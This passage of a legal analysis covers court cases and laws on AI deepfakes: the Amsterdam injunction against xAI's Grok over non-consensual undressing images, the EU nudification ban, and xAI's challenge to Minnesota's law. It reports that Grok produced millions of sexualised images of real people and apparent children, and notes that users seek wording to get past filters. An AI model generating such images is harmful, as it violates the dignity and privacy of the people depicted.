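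Copying AB 2839 into a model specification would be a mistake, because a model cannot predict what will harm a candidate's prospects. The part of the definition about authentic-looking recordings is more useful. A voice generator also has an advantage over a platform because it has the script its user typed, while X would have had to find out whether Harris really said the words in an uploaded clip. The rule against realistic recordings of words the person never said would have stopped Kohls's video as well as the fake Scholz speech.

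That is a serious loss, since the video criticised a presidential candidate during a campaign, which American law protects as strongly as any speech. A developer that wants to leave room for satire could refuse only requests for realistic clips that give false information about when, where, how or whether to vote, or that show a candidate withdrawing or conceding. This rule would block the New Hampshire robocalls and the Connolly clip but allow the Harris video, perhaps with a short spoken notice that the user could trim off.

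The narrower rule seems better for a general-purpose voice generator in the United States, although it would allow some fakes that damage candidates by making them appear to express ugly opinions. If a single company refused Kohls, he could use another generator or hire an impressionist. If every large developer adopted the broader rule, satirists would have far fewer alternatives, and no court could review the restriction under the First Amendment.

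## The Netherlands: the order against Grok's undressing images

On 26 March 2026 an Amsterdam judge ordered xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, to stop generating images that undress people who live in the Netherlands and have not agreed to it. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) describes this as the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over such material. Unlike the makers of the disputed videos in California, who went to court to defend them, xAI did not claim a right to make the images. Its lawyers said that Grok could no longer make them, and the case depended on whether that was true.

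### Three million images in eleven days

The chronology in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) starts on about 29 December 2025, when Elon Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit pictures posted there. Users soon produced many undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children, which caused a public outcry. xAI's lawyers later said that on about 4 January the company had tightened its filters against sexual images of children. Around 9 January it restricted image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Two days later *The Guardian* reported that it could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis and post them on X. xAI added further restrictions on 20 January, according to its lawyers.

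On 22 January the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X, and used AI to help classify them. The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%, which scales up to 3,002,712. CCDH also estimated that 23,338 images appeared to show children, which corresponds to only about 100 pictures in the sample.

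With a sample this large, chance hardly affects the total of 3 million, though it could move the figure for children by about a fifth either way. Classification errors probably matter more. The New York Times (2026) made its own, deliberately conservative count over nine days and found that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. CCDH's total is higher partly because it also counted men and children and covered two more days.

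Neither figure is a count of victims, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed, and some users may have asked for images of themselves or of invented people. The claimant in Amsterdam told the court that 23,000 of the images "qualify as child sexual abuse material", a legal category, but the judge kept to CCDH's wording, that they "appear to depict children".

### The road to court

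The claimant was Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that began in 1995 as a hotline for reporting child sexual abuse material. According to Offlimits' *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026), its helpline received more than 12,000 requests for help in 2025, over 9,000 of them about sexual images. Jahangir reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly.

On 4 February Offlimits demanded that three companies stop: xAI, the American company X Corp., and X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), the Irish company that runs X in Europe. It got no answer at first, so it applied to the court on 19 February and served its summons on the 24th. The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted intimate images of real people without consent, and invited Offlimits to a meeting on 9 March. At the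 meeting, Offlimits said its own tests had produced such images, and the lawyers asked for the accounts, prompts and results. Offlimits tested Grok again later that day and sent them examples on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

The procedure was a *kort geding*, in which a Dutch judge hears both sides quickly. The order works much like an interim injunction, except that a full trial usually need not follow. Offlimits had reason to prefer this procedure, since its earlier full action against a Dutch pornography site had taken more than two years.

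Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect the interests of a group, and because Offlimits asked for no damages, the judge did not require it to name any victims. This is a considerable advantage over the Delhi cases, where claimants start by proving that they are famous. Victims of nudification often do not know which tool made the picture, and many would not want to be named in a lawsuit. The companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to negotiate, but the judge pointed out that they had ignored its first letter.

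### Real people and invented children

Offlimits wanted to stop two kinds of image, and the judge needed a separate legal ground for each.

For images of real people, the order rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company that feeds one into an image generator is processing that person's data. The companies did not dispute this. The GDPR also allowed a Dutch court to hear the claim, because it lets people sue where they live. xAI's European privacy policy named xAI as the *controller*, the party that decides why and how data is processed and so has most of the duties. The judge held that images of non-consensual nudity breach the GDPR but did not cite a specific provision.

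The GDPR does not cover invented minors, so for them the judge relied on Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, the general rule on wrongful acts, which covers conduct contrary to unwritten standards of proper behaviour. The judge held that facilitating the generation of child sexual abuse material breaks those standards and contributes to "a climate of online transgressive behaviour" that harms the group Offlimits represents. The wrong therefore does not depend on an identified victim. Offlimits had also relied on portrait rights, criminal law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, but the judge did not need these grounds.

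The judge did not decide whether any particular image was illegal child sexual abuse material, because it was enough that users could push at the boundary and that doubt remained about the safeguards. Offlimits had submitted a sexualised picture of a girl it put at about 14, but the girl was fictional and nobody could establish her age.

### The tool and the person who uses it

xAI argued that the user makes the image and merely uses Grok as a tool. The judge answered that a court can issue an injunction whether or not the company is itself liable. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, alongside any users who are liable for making or spreading them.

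The judge called xAI an "internet intermediary", a term that usually describes someone who passes on other people's material, and left open whether xAI is a maker in its own right. That question would matter in a claim for damages. The judge's reasoning is still convincing for an injunction. A paintbrush manufacturer cannot stop a painter halfway through a picture, but xAI can stop an image because its software receives every request and produces every image.

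### What happened on 9 March

The judge required Offlimits only to raise justified doubts that the companies could not dispel, not to prove that Grok generally failed. The main exhibit was a sexualised video that Offlimits had made with Grok on 9 March from a photograph of a real person. Grok did not check whether that person had consented.

The judge stressed that this had been possible on the same day the companies' lawyers issued their categorical denial. By the judgment's own chronology, they had sent the denial three days earlier, and their letter of 9 March said only that they could not verify Offlimits's claim. The error makes little difference, because the earlier letter had said that strict safeguards for real people "remain in place", and three days later they did not work.

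In its earlier research on Grok, Offlimits used only photographs of real people who had agreed to take part. If it did the same on 9 March, the video wronged nobody, although the judge considered it a breach of the rights of the person shown. The test would still show the danger, because Grok would have done the same with a stranger's photograph.

The companies told the court they had repeated Offlimits's prompts and that Grok on X had refused them. The judge found this insufficient. The safeguards the lawyers described covered X and the Grok website, but apparently not the separate Grok app. The lawyers also said they had not tested prompts with underage ages, because that is forbidden. The judge held that they therefore could not claim so firmly that Grok was unable to produce such material. This is awkward for developers, because the test that would prove their filters work might be a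 crime.

### The order

The judge forbade xAI to generate or distribute sexual images through any feature by which "persons are partially or wholly undressed without having given their express consent", if those people live in the Netherlands. The judge also forbade xAI to produce, distribute, offer, display or possess in the Netherlands any images that count as child pornography under Dutch law. xAI must confirm to Offlimits in writing how it has complied.

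The other two companies may not offer Grok on X while xAI is in breach. For XIUC, this covers a breach of either ban. For X Corp., it covers only a breach of the ban on undressing, because the judge had no jurisdiction over pictures of fictional people that an American company distributes outside the Netherlands. Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The order took effect immediately, and an appeal would not automatically suspend it. A summary of the case from May, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026), does not mention an appeal.

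### Obeying the order without knowing who lives where

Two conditions in the ban on undressing depend on whether the person in a photograph has consented and where that person lives. Grok does not check for consent and has no information about residence.

The order applies only when the victim lives in the Netherlands, which leads to odd results. xAI breaks it if a user in Brazil uses Grok to undress a woman living in Utrecht, but not if a user in Utrecht does the same to a woman living in Antwerp. xAI therefore can't use the user's location to tell which images are banned. Offlimits (2026) concluded that the company may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, and Offlimits's lawyer, Karlijn Han, told Jahangir the same. The order does not go that far, since the judge limited it to Dutch residents, but in practice xAI can be sure of complying only if Grok undresses no one.

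Consent is easier to deal with. A model without evidence of consent can assume there is none. A general-purpose system can then follow the order by refusing to undress anyone in a photograph. This rule is broader than the law, because the system would also refuse an adult who wants to edit a picture of herself this way. She could use a specialised service that verifies identity, and the inconvenience to her seems small compared with the harm to people who never agreed.

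The order's wording is still unclear in two places. It is debatable whether putting someone in a bikini "partially" undresses them, although the judge's account of the January scandal suggests that it does. The word "functionality", which also appears in the Dutch original, the Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), is ambiguous too. It could mean that a single forbidden image breaches the order, or that xAI breaches it only if Grok offers undressing as a feature users can rely on.

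That difference matters for the companies' argument that nobody can guarantee 100% compliance. Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI's Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images* reports that xAI also told the hearing that it could not rule out abuse and blamed malicious users. The judge replied that this contradicted the claim that Grok could not make such material, and added that the companies would never have to pay if they had made such images impossible, as they said.

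This is a good answer to lawyers who had overstated their case, but it does not address the technical problem that filters on image generators sometimes fail and determined users look for wording that gets past them. On the stricter reading, a developer whose filters fail once in ten million requests pays the same daily penalty as one with no filters. The risk is smaller in practice, because Offlimits would have to prove a breach and Dutch procedural law allows a judge to reduce or lift a penalty when compliance is impossible. Still, a developer could not tell from the order how good its safeguards have to be.

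### How the Charter reaches a chatbot company

The judge cited no article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the case concerned rights that the Charter protects: respect for private life (Article 7), protection of personal data (Article 8), and freedom of expression and information (Article 11). The Charter is addressed to the EU's institutions and to governments applying EU law. The GDPR turns Articles 7 and 8 into detailed duties that private companies owe directly to individuals, so a victim can rely on the GDPR without first arguing that the Charter itself binds private companies.

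A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Consent is one. Another is the controller's own legitimate interest, which counts only if the individual's rights do not outweigh it, so the company has to do its own balancing. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which include data about a person's sex life. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing them without explicit consent or one of a few other exceptions. Offlimits argued that sexual deepfakes fall under this ban. (The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which matters more for false statements by chatbots.)

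The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so it might not cover a man who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photograph and shows the result to nobody. But a recital in its preamble makes clear that this exemption does not cover companies that supply the means for such private use. The law can therefore apply to the company that supplies the generator even when it does not apply to the user, which is a better reply to xAI's argument about tools than the one the judge gave. It also covers much of the wrong that Kirkpatrick saw in a deepfake nobody else ever sees, because the processing takes place whether or not anyone publishes the result.

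Article 85 of the GDPR requires governments to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to make exemptions for journalism, scholarship, art and literature where necessary. Dutch law lifts the ban on processing sensitive data as far as a journalistic or artistic purpose requires. An artist who makes a realistic nude of a prime minister to mock him as having nothing left to offer could invoke this exemption, and a court would have to weigh the satire against the politician's privacy.

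The company that supplies the generator would have more difficulty. In a 2014 case about Google's search engine, the EU's Court of Justice said Google did not appear to qualify for the journalism exemption, though the newspapers it linked to could. The supplier of a generator that millions of people use for every kind of purpose is in a similar position. None of the defences the Amsterdam judge discussed relied on free expression, so the judge did not rule on that argument.

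### Russmedia and checking before publication

Four months before the Amsterdam ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how far a company must go to check for consent. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), describes the facts. On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, publi24.ro, offering a woman's sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number, all without her consent. Russmedia, the site's owner, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A court in Cluj awarded her €7,000, a second court reversed the award because Russmedia was only a host, and a third asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

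The Court of Justice held on 2 December 2025 that the marketplace was a controller of the data, even though a user had written the advertisement. It therefore has to take these steps:

1. Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data.
2. It must verify whether the advertiser is the person the data are about.
3. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies.
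4. It must take security measures against the copying of such advertisements to other sites.

The operator cannot avoid these duties by invoking the EU's liability exemption for hosts. The Frankfurt court that upheld Eckart von Hirschhausen's complaint had required Meta to act once he notified it of an illegal post. Under *Russmedia*, the duty starts before anybody complains. The Court of Justice also treated the advertisement as sensitive data even though its claim about the woman was false, which supports Offlimits's view that a fabricated nude is sensitive data too.

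*Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) places *Russmedia* in the context of the non-consensual use of a person's image. Lawyers disagree about how far the case extends. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether such checks are proportionate and feasible for small companies or sites with many advertisements. An article on LexBlog urges caution because the case involved sensitive data and a severe breach of privacy. Both points matter for a site that hosts millions of ordinary posts.

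They carry less weight for a company that runs an image generator. Russmedia would have to search its advertisements for sensitive ones, whereas a generator already has to interpret a request for a nude before it can draw one. Verifying the identity of the person in a photograph is as hard for xAI as for a marketplace, but the Court has already set refusal as the default.

Offlimits based much of its summons on *Russmedia* and stressed that xAI's terms, like Russmedia's, gave the company broad rights over users' content. The judge reached a similar result but did not cite *Russmedia*, and relied on xAI's privacy policy to find that it was a controller. Whether *Russmedia* applies to image generators is therefore still open, although Jahangir writes that the Amsterdam court applied the same logic.

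### The Commission's investigation

On 5 January the European Commission's spokesman said of Grok's sexual images, "This is not spicy. This is illegal." On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation of X under the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. It is examining whether X did so before adding Grok's features in the EU, and said that the risks "appear to have materialised". That investigation and inquiries by the Irish data-protection authority and the British regulator Ofcom were still running when the Amsterdam judge ruled two months later.

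The Commission's task also differs from the judge's because the Amsterdam order concerns only what Grok does from now on. X could have broken the DSA by launching the feature without a proper risk assessment, even if Grok never produces another illegal image.

### The EU ban

On the day of the Dutch judgment, the European Parliament voted for an explicit ban on nudification systems. The Commission's original proposal to amend the AI Act had contained no such ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and national governments had added one to their negotiating position that month. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but IRIS gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for the ban itself.

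The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate, without an identifiable person's consent, realistic images, video or audio of that person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The recitals list the intimate parts, and they exclude cartoonish or physically impossible bodies and realistic pictures of partly naked people whose intimate parts are hidden.

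A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban if the system is intended for such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them, unless these involve significant technical modification of the system. It must also correct misuse that it observes or learns of from reports.

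This answers the argument about perfect compliance much better than the Amsterdam judge did. A developer whose good filters fail once does not break the ban, but one that ignores reports of failure may. In April, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had called for a similar ban, limited to systems without adequate safeguards, and warned of side effects for open-source AI. The final recitals take open-source release into account, presumably because a developer can't repair copies that others have already downloaded.

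The ban also protects any identifiable person, so residence is no longer a problem. Consent is still an issue, because a system built for adult material must be able to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, while a general-purpose model can simply refuse. The ban lists the body parts it covers, which leaves little room for dispute among careful readers. A developer could write the ban into a model specification almost unchanged: "Do not make a realistic image of a real person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without verified consent." The hardest part is telling real people from invented ones, and a model can avoid most mistakes by treating every uploaded photograph as a picture of a real person.

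In the recitals, the EU also justifies the ban as a limit on freedom of expression under Article 11 of the Charter. The ban protects dignity, private life and personal data, among other rights, and is "closely tailored" to realistic depictions without consent. EU legislators weighed these rights against freedom of expression in advance, as American courts expect legislatures to do, so a model does not have to repeat the balancing for each request.

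Many of the images that caused the outcry in January put women in bikinis, and the ban is worded so precisely that it does not cover those if the intimate parts stay hidden. The Amsterdam order probably covers them, and the GDPR still applies to the photographs they were made from. Most people would find it degrading to discover such a picture of themselves circulating at work, so a developer that cares about the victims should refuse these edits too, as X promised to do on 14 January.

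The recitals also address the companies' claim that they could not lawfully test for child abuse material. Under the recitals, testing to check compliance is legitimate where national law provides a defence for it, but this doesn't help a developer in a country without one.

Euronews (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large platforms, according to Cuatrecasas, so it will supervise Grok on X. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans, so the Office does not have detailed guidance yet. xAI has failed to block a Minnesota law against nudification tools, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

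The EU ban does not cover a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph. Its rules on use apply to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Such cases remain a matter for criminal law, and Dutch law already forbids making or sharing deepfake nudes without consent.

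## Minnesota: xAI's challenge to a ban on nudification tools

On 27 July 2026, four months after the Amsterdam judge's order, xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, to block a new state law against tools that undress people in pictures. The company argued that the law violates the First Amendment, whereas in Amsterdam it had only denied that Grok could still make such images. Its argument raises the question of whether an image generator's output is speech and, if so, whose.

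### What the law forbids

The ban is chapter 72 of Minnesota's 2026 laws and took effect on 1 August. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1. Under the definition quoted in the office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), to "nudify" is to alter or generate an image or video so that it shows an intimate part that was not visible in the unaltered original of an identifiable person. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual.

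The definition of "intimate part" comes from Minnesota's law on sexual offences. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* quotes it as the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being". That list suits pictures less well than it suits a crime of unwanted touching, where clothing makes little difference. Anyone in swimming trunks shows an inner thigh, and the words "a human being" make no obvious exception for men's chests.

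The comparison with an original is simple if the user uploads a photograph. It is harder if the user only types a request for a picture of a named governor as a sumo wrestler, because careful readers could disagree about whether such a picture has an "original" and whether an old photograph of the governor at the beach would count as one.

Minnesota's reasonable-viewer test is also narrow, because it concerns only whether viewers would take the body for the person's own. German courts, by contrast, consider whether viewers would take a whole clip for a recording. Someone may know that a senator never stood in a boxing ring and still suppose that the bare torso is his. The reasonable viewer can't be the user who requested the image, because that user knows the body is invented, so no image would ever meet the definition. A prominent "AI-generated" label might take an image outside the law,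 though, which is the loophole AlgorithmWatch criticised in the German plans.

The law applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or software that lets others nudify images, but it does not punish the person who types the prompt, as Constantin (2026) explains in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. Liability does not depend on the company's intentions or on whether the person in the picture consented.

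The law has one exception, according to *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a description written for the Minnesota House. The law exempts tools that require "the substantial application of technological or artistic skill by a human creator" who directs and controls the output. This covers a traditional photo editor but not a generator that needs only one line of text. The boundary will be hard to draw because Photoshop now includes a generator that fills in part of a picture from a typed request, and a person who runs an open model at home needs skill to install it but very little to make each picture.

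### xAI's objections

xAI argues that the law is overbroad and that it restricts speech by its content, which would trigger strict scrutiny. Its evidence for overbreadth is a series of harmless pictures. Gizmodo reports that it submitted a generated image of Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker and former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, and warned that the law could also cover shirtless men and people in swimwear. Its other examples include politicians in a reflecting pool and a male politician as a bare-chested strongman. The law has no exception for images with political, scientific, educational, journalistic, artistic, medical or religious value.

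The company also objects that the law ignores consent. An adult cannot use Grok to make a nude picture of herself, even for her own use. A surgeon who wanted to show a patient how she would likely look after breast reconstruction could face the same obstacle, unless the software required enough skill to qualify for the exception.

xAI's best point is that the law has no safe harbour for companies that try to comply. Suppose Minnesotans make a million edits in a month and a company's filters miss ten forbidden images. The company faces penalties of up to $5 million even if no competitor has better filters. Minnesota's legislators could have excused companies with adequate safeguards, as the EU's new ban does.

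Finally, xAI says the state has less restrictive means. Minnesota already bans spreading sexual deepfakes without consent, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove them.

### The state's reply

Ellison's lawyers answer that the ban regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature. They compare it to the federal ban on software that breaks copy protection, which an appeals court upheld in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024). That court likened the trade in such software to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, which is not speech just because the buyer wants to read.

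On this view, xAI has no speech of its own at stake. In its own papers, the company calls Grok Imagine, its image generator, a "tool" and a "product", and describes its output as images and videos "that users create". The state also argues that xAI cannot assert the rights of those users, because it bans people who undress others with Grok and has sued some of them. But the users whose rights xAI is actually invoking are those who want to make images of, for example, the governor as a sumo wrestler, and xAI has every reason to defend them.

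The state's claim that the law is content-neutral is hard to accept, because whether the ban covers a picture depends on what the picture shows. The Attorney General's Office relies on older cases in which judges looked mainly at a law's purpose, but in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a good purpose does not make a law content-neutral if it is content-based on its face. The state also argues that the ban would survive strict scrutiny even if it is content-based.

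The state largely concedes xAI's point on swimwear. It distinguishes a competitive swimmer who poses in a Speedo from a fully clothed person whom software puts into one, and says the law "only reaches the latter". The ban therefore covers some pictures without nudity. That scope is defensible because it includes the bikini edits that the EU's ban leaves out, but it also makes the law much broader than its popular name suggests.

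The state says the ban fully exempts parody because nobody takes parody for fact, but it also says a satirist could lawfully make the shirtless strongman in Photoshop, without automatic tools. These answers fit together badly, because the satirist would not need Photoshop if the definition already excluded the strongman. The Supreme Court's parody cases depend on whether readers believe the story, whereas the test under this law is whether they believe the body is real. In a footnote, the state proposes that the federal court ask the Minnesota Supreme Court what "intimate part" means if that is unclear, which gives little reassurance to a company facing $500,000 per mistake.

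The state's strongest argument is procedural. Because xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, it must show under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. It offered a handful of examples and no estimate of how many lawful pictures the ban would stop. Its complaint also disclosed that it had made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026. Those reports are only a rough measure of the law's legitimate applications, because they can include material unrelated to undressing a real person, but xAI has the data for a better count.

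### Whose speech is a picture made on request?

The argument about tools is part of a wider dispute among legal scholars over whether free-speech rights protect AI output. None of the main participants thinks an AI system has such rights of its own. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue that the output is still protected because of the rights of developers, readers and users. A developer's choices about training and permitted answers resemble a publisher's. Readers have a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down a restriction on foreign communist mail, although the foreign senders could hardly claim First Amendment rights themselves. And a person who writes or draws with AI is speaking with its help, as a photographer does with a camera.

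Peter Salib (2024) disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, arguing that a developer communicates nothing in particular by releasing a system that can produce almost any statement, including many the developer would reject. Salib argues that the user isn't speaking either, since someone who asks a question is not the author of the answer. He accepts that AI can help people speak and learn, but thinks laws about its output should face the milder scrutiny that courts apply to rules about speech-related tools and services.

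Salib's account is most convincing for long answers to short questions, where most of the ideas in the text come from neither the developer nor the user. It is less convincing for the sumo picture. The user thought of the joke, chose the governors and wanted other people to laugh, so the picture carries the user's message even though software drew it. The same reasoning applies to a man who asks for a picture of a colleague without her clothes, because he has chosen what it shows. The better reason for restricting him is the harm he does to her, and the state can rely on that reason while accepting that pictures are expression.

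Few judges have considered whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with its chatbots. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech, since the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

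Minnesota cites *Garcia* because Conway treated the chatbot app as a product. But she also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, which is close to what Minnesota says xAI may not do. The outputs also differ, because a chatbot's sentences surprise the reader, while a nudification tool produces roughly what the user requested.

Whether a company calls the pictures its own expression or its users' also affects its liability. If xAI called them its own, it would have a stronger constitutional claim, but it would struggle to deny responsibility for them in a damages suit or to claim Section 230 immunity as a host. In both Amsterdam and Minnesota it has presented the user as the author, so its free-speech case depends on the rights of users, who are not in court.

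### Three women and a trusted friend

Minnesota's main reason for regulating the tool itself is that rules on distribution come too late. Three women, Molly Kelly, Jessica Guistolise and Megan Hurley, told a House committee in February 2026 that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual deepfakes of them. He had been the best friend of Kelly's husband for 20 years. Guistolise testified that he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and targeted more than 80 other women.

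Kelly was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work because she did not know who had the images. Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while helping to identify and notify the others. When Guistolise goes out to dinner with her husband, she still wonders, "who knows that I am one of them?"

The testimony supports the state's argument better than statistics would. Much of the harm these women described came from learning that the pictures existed and not knowing where they were. A law against publication could not have prevented that, and it does not help a victim who cannot prove that the pictures were published. The advocacy group RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims do not know who made the images, which leaves many with nobody to sue or report.

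It also fits Kirkpatrick's view that making such a picture is already a wrong. The Attorney General's Office takes nearly the same position, writing that "dignitary harm occurs at the moment of nudification". xAI replies that the state's interest in stopping people from spreading fakes differs from its interest in stopping people from making them. American courts have often accepted the first interest but have rarely had to consider the second.

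However, the testimony does not show that the state had to ignore consent or impose liability regardless of fault. Minnesota could also have punished the man who made the pictures, whether or not he shared them. Such a law would restrict far less lawful speech, although it would not reach anonymous offenders or people abroad. Legislators might reasonably want a law against the tools as well as one against the men who use them, since one tool can serve thousands of such men.

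### The federal alternative

xAI points to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime knowingly to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and it applies to "digital forgeries" as well as real photographs. A forgery is an intimate image, made or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one.

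When the forgery depicts an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person did not voluntarily expose in a public or commercial setting what the image shows, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher either intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly host users' content to give victims a way to report intimate images. These platforms must remove a reported image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these duties. They apply to X, but probably not to an app whose only purpose is to generate images for its user.

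Most of the constitutional doubts concern the removal rules. Unlike the criminal provisions, they have no exception for matters of public concern. The person who posted an image has no right to respond before the platform removes it. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from liability, while one that leaves up an unlawful picture risks a federal penalty, so a cautious platform will delete almost anything on request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned of such excessive removal before the Act passed. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has campaigned for years to outlaw intimate images shared without consent, also had serious reservations about the removal rules. Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

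The criminal half is on firmer legal ground, since it resembles state laws that judges have already upheld. But it applies only to publication, so it would not have covered the man in Minnesota unless he had shown the pictures to someone. In a filing of 18 August, the US Justice Department took no side on the injunction, but argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, Constantin reports.

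### What *Casillas* decided

The leading Minnesota case on real intimate images is *State v. Casillas* (2020). Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's passwords to get into her accounts, found a video of her having sex with another man, and sent it to dozens of people. He argued that the statute the state charged him under violated the First Amendment. An intermediate court agreed, but the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed.

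Ellison's lawyers overstate the ruling when they cite it to show that intimate images shared without consent are "constitutionally unprotected". The court declined to place such images outside the First Amendment but held that the statute survived strict scrutiny. It found that the state had a compelling interest in protecting people from a severe invasion of privacy, and that the law was narrow enough to serve that interest. The state had to prove that the defendant spread the image intentionally and knew or should have known that the person had not consented and had expected privacy. The statute also contained exceptions, including one for images of public interest. The supreme courts of Vermont and Illinois had upheld similar laws a year earlier, and the Illinois court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy.

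*Casillas* therefore helps Minnesota by showing that a law in this area can survive strict scrutiny, but it is an awkward precedent for chapter 72. The earlier statute was narrow because it required intent and lack of consent and included exceptions, and the nudification ban has none of these features. The court's privacy reasoning also fits less well, because Casillas exposed something true and secret, while a nudified photograph reveals nothing about the person's body.

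*United States v. Anderson* (2014) is a closer match. A man had pasted his underage half-sister's face onto a picture of two adults having sex and sent it to her. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which is now hearing xAI's case, applied strict scrutiny to his conviction because nobody had abused a child to make the picture. It still upheld the conviction, because such an image harms the child whose face it uses. The Eighth Circuit has therefore accepted that the harm from a sexual fake of a real person can justify restricting speech. But the victim in that case was a child, and the defendant had acted knowingly.

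### xAI loses on delay, then wins a pause

xAI asked for an emergency order on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused two days later. In Frank's *Order* (2026), which is two pages long, he noted that Minnesota's governor had signed the law nearly three months earlier, and wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". He made no finding on free speech.

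On 4 September Frank also refused an interim injunction. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He wrote that the company would have sued sooner if it had really feared such harm. xAI had warned of penalties and of losing money and users, but Frank found that it had not shown those losses were likely to happen soon, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

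The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional. He also did not discuss which side was likely to win on that point, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, AI Challenge Watch's timeline of the case. He called the constitutional issues complex and promised to consider them fully when he ruled on the state's motion to dismiss the suit. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that the ruling allowed the state to impose fines in the meantime.

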